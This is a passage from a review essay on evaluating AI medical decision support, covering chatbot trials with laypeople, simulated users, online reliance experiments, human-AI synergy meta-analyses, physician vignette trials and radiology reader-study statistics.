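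The second drop was larger than the first for all three models. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. A participant who copied every suggestion would have scored about twice as well, because one correct condition was enough to count as a success. The gap between 94.9 and 34.5 percent therefore partly reflects how few conditions people wrote down, and it probably makes them seem to have learned less than they did. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because the researchers scored both groups by the same rule.

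In one pair of conversations, two participants had the same scenario, in which a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck pointed to bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, because the two participants' messages were very similar. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, pointed out that only the first participant had stressed how suddenly the headache began, which could explain the different advice. Even so, patients often don't know which facts matter, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) likewise concluded that chatbots need to get much better at asking the right questions.

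### Whether MedQA or simulated patients gave any warning

Bean and colleagues selected the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on those questions with its users' results. The MedQA score was higher in all 30 comparisons for identifying conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases a model scored over 80 percent while its users scored below 20. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a developer couldn't have used MedQA to predict which scenarios users would do badly on.

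Some of that lack of correlation may be noise. Only six of the questions concerned tinnitus, so a single answer moved that score by 17 points. Three models are also too few to show whether MedQA is useful for choosing between models, which is what developers often use it for. It is becoming less useful for that anyway as scores approach the maximum. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reported that Gemini led a recent comparison on licensing-exam questions with 97.4 percent. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT came first with 88.0 percent and Gemini scored 79.3, so the top model can differ even between two benchmarks.

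Bean and colleagues also simulated patients by having GPT-4o play the participant. They gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, compared with 94.9 percent for the models alone, so the simulation reproduced roughly half of the loss seen with human participants. They chose the right care 57.3 percent of the time, about the same as the models alone, so the simulation reproduced none of the loss on that measure.

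The researchers also fitted a line to see whether the simulated patients' accuracy in each scenario predicted people's accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better in one scenario than in another, people also did 10 points better, while a slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

| Slope, with margin of error | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
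| Choosing the right care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Naming a relevant condition | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for choosing care look weaker than they are because, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose correctly either every time or never, whereas real people varied. A slope of 0.33 therefore means that GPT-4o's users did about 33 percentage points better in the scenarios that simulated patients got right than in those they got wrong. A difference that large would be a useful warning if it held up, but with only ten scenarios per model the estimate is rough, and for the other two models the data are consistent with no relationship. The simulation showed no sign of helping to predict how well people named conditions.

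Testing with people also required little money for participant payments. Each of the 1,298 people included in the results received £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and the team collected the data in under eight weeks. Staff time surely cost much more, and a study of patients in a clinic would probably be more expensive and take longer. But for a chatbot that millions of people may consult, the cost of a study like this one is a poor reason to rely on simulation alone.

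### People who are really ill

The participants were reading about an illness they didn't have. People who are ill have more reason to decide carefully, and they can answer questions about symptoms that a written scenario leaves out. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they have no written list of symptoms to copy from. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built on Gemini with people describing their own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the Google team randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to talk to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. In the other four, the system drew out more information by asking either standard medical questions or questions it chose itself. The team counted the system as correct if its top five diagnoses included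 the one that the user reported receiving from a clinician. By this measure, the four interviewing versions were on average 27.6 percent more accurate than the user-led one. Letting the model choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the standard ones.

This is good evidence that asking questions can recover some of what people leave out. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in Bean's experiment largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users, but such information accounts for only about half of the loss. The rest occurred after the model had named a relevant condition. The Fitbit study can't show whether interviews help with that part, because the team scored the system's diagnoses rather than what users concluded or did. Only 1,228 users, about 9 percent, reported a clinician's diagnosis. They resembled the other users in age, sex and type of illness,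 but the accuracy figures leave out people whose problem never led to a diagnosis.

A smaller trial did measure people's decisions. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, randomly assigned laypeople to a language model or to a symptom-assessment app, a more traditional kind of program. With a high-performing app, the share who chose the right level of care rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. With the language model it didn't change. So a lack of medical training doesn't prevent people from benefiting from decision support, and the trouble in Bean's experiment may lie in how people and chatbots exchange information. (Physicians have had difficulty making use of language models too.)

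### Newer models

All three models in Bean's experiment were available by mid-2024, and current ones are far more capable, so Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance. They also doubt that higher benchmark scores will automatically mean better results with real users. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the study's co-authors answered the complaint that the models were outdated by citing studies that found similar problems in newer systems.

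One such study tested ChatGPT Health, a more recent product. As *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarizes it, the product advised evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, instead of an emergency department, in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. In borderline cases, its recommendations also shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. These results show failures in the model's advice but don't measure what people would do with it. They suggest that being able to pass medical exams had not made the model reliable at the simpler task of deciding when to send someone to hospital.

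Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of Bean's experiment with models from 2026. The nearest is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial of two DeepSeek models with 6,360 participants in mainland China. According to its registration, participants read one of 48 scenarios, answered unaided, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

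When results appear, readers should check how many people the researchers excluded. The registration excludes anyone who finished in under 360 seconds with DeepSeek or under 180 seconds with the search engine, and anyone who answered "don't know". Such exclusions can undo the randomization. For example, if hurried users of DeepSeek tend to get poor results, dropping more of them would make the model look better than it is in ordinary use.

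### Making simulated users more realistic

Bean and colleagues used a fairly simple simulated patient, so their results don't show that better ones would fail too. But using a stronger model doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

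The problem could also affect how models behave, because developers use simulated users to train models as well as test them (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026). If simulated patients always volunteer the important symptom, training on them gives a model little reward for asking about it.

Training the simulator on real conversations looks more promising. *ChatBench* (2025) recorded people answering test questions with the help of an AI, trained a simulator on the conversations for 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. Before training, the simulator failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. After training, its accuracy on each question had a correlation with real users' accuracy of 0.63 for one AI system and 0.65 for another. One common way of testing the AI alone gave correlations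 of 0.30 and 0.21.

A developer still has to run a study with people to get the conversations, and the test questions came from the same study as the training ones. Predicting results for a new model, or for patients instead of people answering quiz questions, would be a harder test of the simulator. Bean's team has published its 1,800 conversations, so somebody could try this for medical advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* scores models without needing a realistic user. It checks for specific behaviors that Bean's conversations suggest are important, such as asking key questions first and correcting a patient's unsafe plan.

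### AI agents in place of research participants

Some researchers use AI agents to replace all the participants in an experiment. If this worked, a developer could test several alert designs on simulated clinicians and take only the best one to a human trial. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 12 classic psychology and economics experiments whose effects other researchers had replicated. They gave ten models the original instructions and materials, generated as many simulated participants as the original study had people, and ran the original statistical tests on the answers. They ran each model in four ways: with no role, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with demographic details such as age and occupation, and with those details plus a life story.

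Their first measure is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. If *h* is the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and *a* is the same probability given the simulated data, the basic formula is:

agreement = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

For example, if the human data make an effect 99 percent likely and the simulated data make it 20 percent likely, agreement is 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80, or about 0.21. The version used for scoring also gives a score near zero to a clear effect in the wrong direction. Agents that matched people perfectly would score close to 1 on these experiments because the human effects are so well established. Single models averaged 0.40, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details, scored 0.53. The agents tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it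 almost completely.

On the second measure, which compares effect sizes, the best agent scored 0.265, while an exact repeat of the experiments with people would score about 0.93. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was never above 0.31, and most of the shortfall came from this mismatch in pattern rather than from errors in overall scale. The agents were therefore poor at identifying which effects would be large and which small, which a developer would need to know when choosing between alert designs.

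Adding demographic details improved agreement for nine of the ten models, but adding a life story brought no further gain on average, and mixing answers from different models reduced agreement. Liu, Shang and colleagues also found that larger models did no better. That finding may not extend to the strongest current models, since many of the ten were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. The experiments also date from 1946 to 2007, and none involved advice from an AI. Before relying on simulated clinicians to compare alerts, a developer would need to show that the simulations can reproduce the results of an experiment in which real clinicians used an alert.

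## Online experiments with recruited participants

Researchers can replace simulated users with real people fairly cheaply by running the experiment online. They recruit adults through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do short tasks for small payments, and randomly assign them to different versions of a decision support tool. Bean's study of medical chatbots was one such experiment. Most are simpler, and the program gives one piece of advice on each of a few dozen cases.

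### The standard experiment

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, followed a typical procedure:

1. The participant reads the instructions and takes a short quiz to check that she has understood them.
2. She sees a case and gives an initial answer.
3. She sees the AI's advice.
4. She gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first.
5. After doing this for every case (50 in this experiment), she answers questions about how she saw the AI.

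*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice. The average study had about 309 participants.

This format gives researchers a lot of control. They know the right answer to every question, they can decide where the AI will be wrong, and they can show everyone the same cases. They can also compare several designs at once and repeat the experiment if a result looks doubtful, which is rarely feasible in a hospital trial.

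### Measuring reliance and trust

Asking participants for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from what participants would have said anyway. Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She gets 60 right on her own, the AI gets 75 right, and when they disagree she switches to the AI's answer 60 percent of the time.

| Before she sees the advice | Questions | Times she switches | Right in the end |
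|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Only the AI is right | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Only she is right | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The older measure of *over-reliance* is how often the final answer matches wrong advice, here 19 times out of 25, or 76 percent. But she had already reached the same wrong answer on 10 of those 19 questions, so the AI can't have misled her there. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023 that use only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which she switches when only the AI is right (18 of 30, or 60 percent). *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she keeps her answer when only she is right (6 of 15, or 40 percent). Of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older approach, ten used this one, and two used a third.

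Accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of this participant's performance. Hers rose from 60 to 69 percent only because the AI was right more often than she was, since she switched equally often whether its advice was good or bad. If she switched on 80 percent of disagreements, she would reach 72 percent without being any better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case. As the researchers added more detail to the AI's advice, the share of decisions that counted as appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, but participants were following the AI more often without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

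Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate statements such as "I trust this AI." People who report more trust tend to follow advice more, but their ratings only partly predict this behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation was 0.425, so ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how much people followed the AI. A designer who picks the version of a tool that people trust most may therefore not get the version they use best.

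### When the test task changes the ranking

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two shortcuts that were common in research on AI explanations. One was asking for ratings of trust and preference instead of measuring performance. The other was using a *proxy task*, in which participants predict the AI's output instead of making the decision themselves.

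The team showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI, set to be right 75 percent of the time, explained its decisions by either showing four similar plates or listing the main ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, then guessed the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with one kind of explanation for half of the questions and the other kind for the rest.

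| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct guesses of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

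Both shortcuts would have misled a designer. Results from the proxy task would have led the designer to expect users to prefer the similar plates, but most users preferred the ingredient list in the real task. If the designer had instead relied on ratings from the real task, they would have chosen the ingredient list, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with it.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision. They rated the ingredient list as more mentally demanding, which may be why they liked it less. Participants in the real task, who judged a plate of food, could avoid that work by glancing at the recommendation and accepting a plausible list without checking it against the photograph.

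In a follow-up, 11 people did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as participants in the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that having to talk made these 11 think harder. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use an interface, can change how they use it. But most of the 11 were graduate students, so they may instead have had different tastes from the earlier participants.

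The experiment has weaknesses. The team didn't randomize people between the two tasks, the differences in trust were small, and each participant saw only about three errors with each kind of explanation. But the team repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results. It could afford to repeat them because the original payments totaled less than $1,000, at $2 per person for the proxy task and $5 for the real one.

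### Whether people and AI do better together

Without the AI, people got 46 percent of the meals right, below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. With its recommendations and explanations, they got 74 percent right, no better than the AI's 75 percent on its own. AI support commonly improves people's decisions without making them more accurate than the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They come from the 74 papers, out of 5,126 found in a search, that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers put all the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

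People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Human-AI synergy is harder, because the combination must also do better than AI alone. In the table, a negative number means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Results included | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
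| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI when working alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people when working alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so it is unclear whether people and AI achieve synergy in them. But the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation involves routine work, such as filling in standard text, that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

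The last two rows may matter more for decision support. The meta-analysis describes a set of experiments that used the same design on different tasks, each with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

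The overall average of −0.23 is a poor predictor of how any particular tool will do. An estimated 97.7 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. The search ended in June 2023, so it mostly missed work with modern language models. As AI gets stronger, more tasks will fall in the last row of the table, where having a person make the final decision tends to lower accuracy.

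### Whether the experiments gave people a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same 74 papers and argued that the experiments had put participants at a disadvantage. The studies typically consisted of one session without practice, with a median of 30 cases, and never told participants which answers were right. Those conditions give people little chance to learn when to overrule an AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with *outcome feedback*, where participants saw the correct answer after each case.

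Those ten papers supplied 98 of the 370 results. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them. This might be why Vaccaro's team found no overall benefit from explanations.

The evidence for this is thin. The plausible range for synergy with feedback runs from −0.28 to 0.34, so the true average could easily be negative. The data favored an effect of feedback over no effect by a factor of only 2.36. For studies with explanations the factor was 21, but the group with both explanations and feedback contained just 24 results. More importantly, none of the 74 papers randomly varied feedback, and researchers who provide it may also choose easier tasks or design better experiments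 in other ways. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger's team adjusted for other known study features one at a time, but they still describe it as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 420 undergraduates, though their outcome measure was how often participants followed the AI, not synergy. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then reconsidered five of them with advice from an AI, given either in a conversation or as a one-line hint. On the first four of these five questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong, and a random half of participants saw the correct answer after each one. The fifth was the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI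 always argued for the wrong answer.

Among people who had conversations with the AI and were shown the correct answers, 67 percent gave up their own correct answer if the AI had been right before, compared with 21 percent if it had been wrong. Among those who had conversations but were not shown the correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. This second group had apparently learned nothing useful about the AI from four conversations.

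Feedback made people more skeptical of an AI with a bad record, but those who had watched the AI succeed four times were the most likely to accept a wrong answer from it. An adviser with a perfect record deserves some deference, but this means that feedback can increase over-reliance on a system that is usually right. The setup was extreme, because the researchers instructed the AI to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, which a clinic's software wouldn't normally do.

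Not every experiment should provide feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory often get it late or never, and that outcomes such as a failed job application have many causes. A clinician may not hear what happened to a child with a cough. If a tool's users will get no feedback, an experiment without it is more realistic, and its discouraging result may be correct. If a hospital plans to send clinicians monthly reports on which warnings were right, researchers should give participants similar feedback.

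### Other choices that can change the result

**Expertise.** Twenty of the 22 papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis used laypeople, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. Vaccaro's team found no significant difference between types of participant on average, but found that people's skill relative to the AI mattered a great deal. Someone who judges fat content no better than chance has little basis for overruling an AI. Results from such participants are weak evidence of how a dietitian, who might catch most of the AI's errors, would perform.

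**Incentives.** Participants in an online experiment lose nothing by making a wrong decision about an imaginary patient, so researchers often use money to motivate them. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 97 papers that used paid online participants. Of these, 83 mentioned a basic payment, 52 mentioned a bonus (usually on top of a basic payment), and 8 didn't describe payment at all. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts. The schemes also rewarded different behavior. One study paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65 percent right, which gives participants no reason to try harder once they are safely above that threshold. Another paid 5 cents for each correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one.

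It is unclear how much payment matters. Among the few studies that varied it, Kaur and colleagues report one in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on trust. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy neither raised overall accuracy nor reduced over-reliance, but it did shrink the measured benefit of AI assistance. People working without assistance did better with the bonus on the items that the AI got wrong. An experiment that pays a flat fee could therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI assistance, because participants working without it may not be trying very hard.

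**Real or simulated AI.** Seven of the 22 papers on reliance used a simulated AI, as Buçinca's team did. Simulation lets researchers choose where errors occur, but those errors may be easier or harder to notice than a real model's. A real model may also fail on recognizable kinds of case, so people can learn when to expect errors. If a simulated AI makes its mistakes at random, participants can learn only how often it fails.

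**How often the AI is wrong.** Buçinca's results suggest that the AI's error rate can change which version of a tool works better. With the AI right 75 percent of the time, the accuracy figures in the table imply an overall score of about 74 percent with the similar plates and 73 percent with the ingredient list. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time, the scores would be 72 and 68 percent. With an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, the ingredient list would score higher, at 79 percent to 77. However, the ingredient list's small advantage when the AI was right could be due to chance, and people would probably check a more reliable AI less. Researchers often include many AI errors to have enough to analyze, but a tool that does well under those conditions may not be the best one for a system that rarely fails. Reporting accuracy separately for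 right and wrong advice lets readers redo this calculation with the error rate they expect.

**Practice.** A participant may finish thirty cases in ten minutes, while a clinician might use the same tool for years. A short session can still include some training. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave online workers a teaching phase before testing them, and about half of the workers who received it identified where the AI tended to fail and performed better as a result. An experiment that tests people only on first contact would miss that improvement. Averaging results over a whole session also hides any change between the first case and the last. Only three of the ten papers with feedback in Berger's reanalysis looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

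### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that better experiments of this kind would still measure the wrong thing for clinical tools. Studies of trust and reliance assume that the AI and the clinician are doing the same task, so the clinician can only accept or reject the AI's answer. This is seldom true in real clinical work. A doctor may follow part of a recommendation, use an explanation to justify her decision to a colleague, or see the advice only after she has entered an order, when it is too late to be useful.

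In their most interesting example, an AI suggests an incorrect diagnosis and the clinician accepts it, which an experiment records as over-reliance. In a hospital, the same suggestion might lead her to order a test that could reveal the correct diagnosis. An experiment that offers only a choice of diagnoses can't detect this benefit, and it could also miss harm, such as a needless biopsy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that effect even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. An experiment that forces everyone to choose an answer would also miss this effect, because nobody can say "I don't know". For a clinician, admitting uncertainty is often what leads to a referral or a second opinion.

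Sivaraman's position paper presents no new experiment to show that other measures predict clinical benefit better. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend keeping reliance measures but making them more realistic, for example by letting radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting one. The standard measures still seem reasonable for a tool with a narrow job and a known right answer, such as detecting a fracture on an X-ray.

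An experiment on child-welfare screening suggests that the online format can also work for less clear-cut decisions. Screening workers decide whether a report of possible maltreatment needs an investigation. They may have an AI's risk score, but they also have a written account of the case that the AI doesn't use, and no later event cleanly shows whether their decision was right. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, therefore examined whether people could weigh the AI's prediction against information it lacked. In a randomized online experiment, they had novices practice many AI-assisted decisions quickly, with nothing at stake. After practice, the novices disagreed with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers, and their explanations showed that they used the written accounts to decide when to rely on it.

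This answers part of the objection, since the researchers studied more than whether participants agreed with a known answer, and still did it online with novices. It also supports the view that a single session without practice can underestimate people. But resembling experienced workers is an improvement only if experienced workers judge well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) provides some evidence that they do. It found that call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode a screening tool in many cases where its risk score was wrong. The novices' match with experts is therefore encouraging, though it can't show whether the same training would lead to better decisions about real children.

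## Professionals working through prepared cases

A hospital choosing a tool needs to know how well its own doctors would perform with it, and trials with novices recruited online can't show this. But doctors are busy and expensive, and researchers can seldom get one for more than an hour or two. They therefore prepare cases whose correct answers they already know, and have professionals work through them with and without AI. Nobody's health depends on these decisions. A case may be a *vignette* (a written summary of a patient), a medical image, or a scene that staff act out in a mock ward.

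### Doctors with GPT-4 on written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Each vignette described a real patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results. The vignettes had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training. All the physicians could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer, so good reasoning earned credit even if the final diagnosis was wrong.

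The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 scored 92 percent on the same cases when the researchers ran it themselves with a refined prompt. So the physicians gained little or nothing from access to a model that did much better than they did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

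Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model well. They received no training, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model at most once. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it or any other explanation. The score for GPT-4 alone is uncertain because it comes from three runs on six cases. Its estimated lead over the physicians without AI was 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. A vignette also suits a language model, because a clinician has already questioned the patient and picked out the facts that matter. In Bean's experiment, members of the public who consulted chatbots lost much of the useful information at that step.

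A second trial had more favorable results for the AI. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five cases about *management*, meaning what to do for a patient once some of the facts are known. Such questions often have no single right answer. A suspicious lump in the lung may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only for repeat scans if the patient has little time left. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent on average and those without it 35.7 percent, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, about the same as the physicians who used it.

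The scoring may account for some of this gain. Graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, which favors longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, the difference fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). If the extra text was padding, the smaller figure is the better estimate, but if GPT-4 reminded physicians of things they would have overlooked, the adjustment removes part of the real benefit. The researchers judged 4.2 percent of the answers written with GPT-4 highly likely to cause harm, against 2.9 percent of the others, but they found a medium likelihood of harm in 8.5 percent of the answers written with GPT-4 and 11.4 percent of the others. Physicians also spent about two minutes longer on each case with GPT-4, which matters more in a clinic than in a paid session.

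It is hard to tell why GPT-4 helped in one trial and not the other. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, lists the task, the information available, the scoring and how physicians interacted with the model as possible reasons, and the trials differed in several of these at once. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent in the trial where physicians didn't benefit, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference.

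### Tests of AI against doctors

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that drew much more attention than either trial. It tested MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of physicians who debate a case. The test improves on ordinary vignettes by revealing the facts gradually. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that the doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to ask questions and order tests. A second language model holds the full case record and answers each request, making up a realistic result for any test whose result isn't in the record. A third model grades the final diagnosis.

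*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Park (2026), in a report for the Korean news site iNews24, puts physicians without references at 22 percent on the hard cases. Park also relays the objection that a lone generalist is a weak comparison, because a hospital would send cases like these to specialists or a team.

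The study would not have measured decision support even with stronger physicians, because none of them had access to MAI-DxO. Comparing the AI alone with doctors alone is a poor guide to how much the AI would help them. In Goh's diagnostic trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians, but giving them access to it raised their scores by about 2 points. A large lead shows how much doctors could gain if they took all of the AI's advice, but not how much of it they would take.

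The same applies to an earlier study in *Science*, which used real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. This result is strong evidence about the model and makes trials of doctors using such models more worthwhile.

### Reader studies

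Trials with radiologists and other specialists who interpret images are usually *reader studies*, in which all the specialists read the same images with and without AI. Most use a *crossover* design, in which each specialist reads every image twice, once with AI and once without. This compares each reader with herself. Radiologists differ a good deal in skill, so if a small study used separate groups, a few strong readers in one group could easily obscure the AI's effect. Half of the readers start with the AI and half without it, so that practice doesn't favor either condition.

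Researchers leave a *washout period* between the two readings, often of four weeks or more, so that the readers forget the images. Otherwise a radiologist might find a tumor "unaided" because she remembers where the AI marked it. Washout works fairly well for images, since the normal mammograms in a set of two hundred look much alike. Physicians are more likely to remember the answer to a puzzling written case, which is a good reason to use separate groups for vignettes, as both of Goh's trials did.

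The statistics of a reader study are easy to get wrong. Suppose 5 radiologists read 200 scans in both conditions, and their accuracy is 6 points higher with the AI. An analyst might treat this as 1,000 independent comparisons. But if the AI happens to be very good on one scan, all five readers will gain on it together, and if one radiologist ignores computers, she will gain nothing on any of the 200. The hospital wants to know about other radiologists and other patients, so the analyst has to treat the readers and the cases as two samples, each with its own uncertainty:

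variance of the average gain = *r*² / (number of readers) + *c*² / (number of cases) + *e*² / (readers × cases)

Here *r* is how much the gain varies from reader to reader, *c* is how much it varies from case to case, and *e* is the remaining variation. With invented but reasonable values of 6, 30 and 40 points, the variance is 7.2 + 4.5 + 1.6 = 13.3, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. The AI may therefore have made no difference. The analyst who counted 1,000 independent comparisons would get a margin of about 3 points and conclude that the AI had a clear benefit. Doubling the number of radiologists would reduce the correct margin to 5.8 points, but doubling the number of scans would reduce it only to 6.3, because the first term stays at 7.2 however many scans the five radiologists read.

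### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

The physicians in Goh's diagnostic trial could use GPT-4 however they liked. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians the same six cases but told them how to work with the AI. The researchers built a version of GPT-4 that would make its own assessment and comment on where it agreed with and differed from the physician's. One group of 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI and could read its opinion before forming their own. The other 43 answered first with their normal resources, then pasted in the case and their answers, which they could revise after reading the AI's reply.

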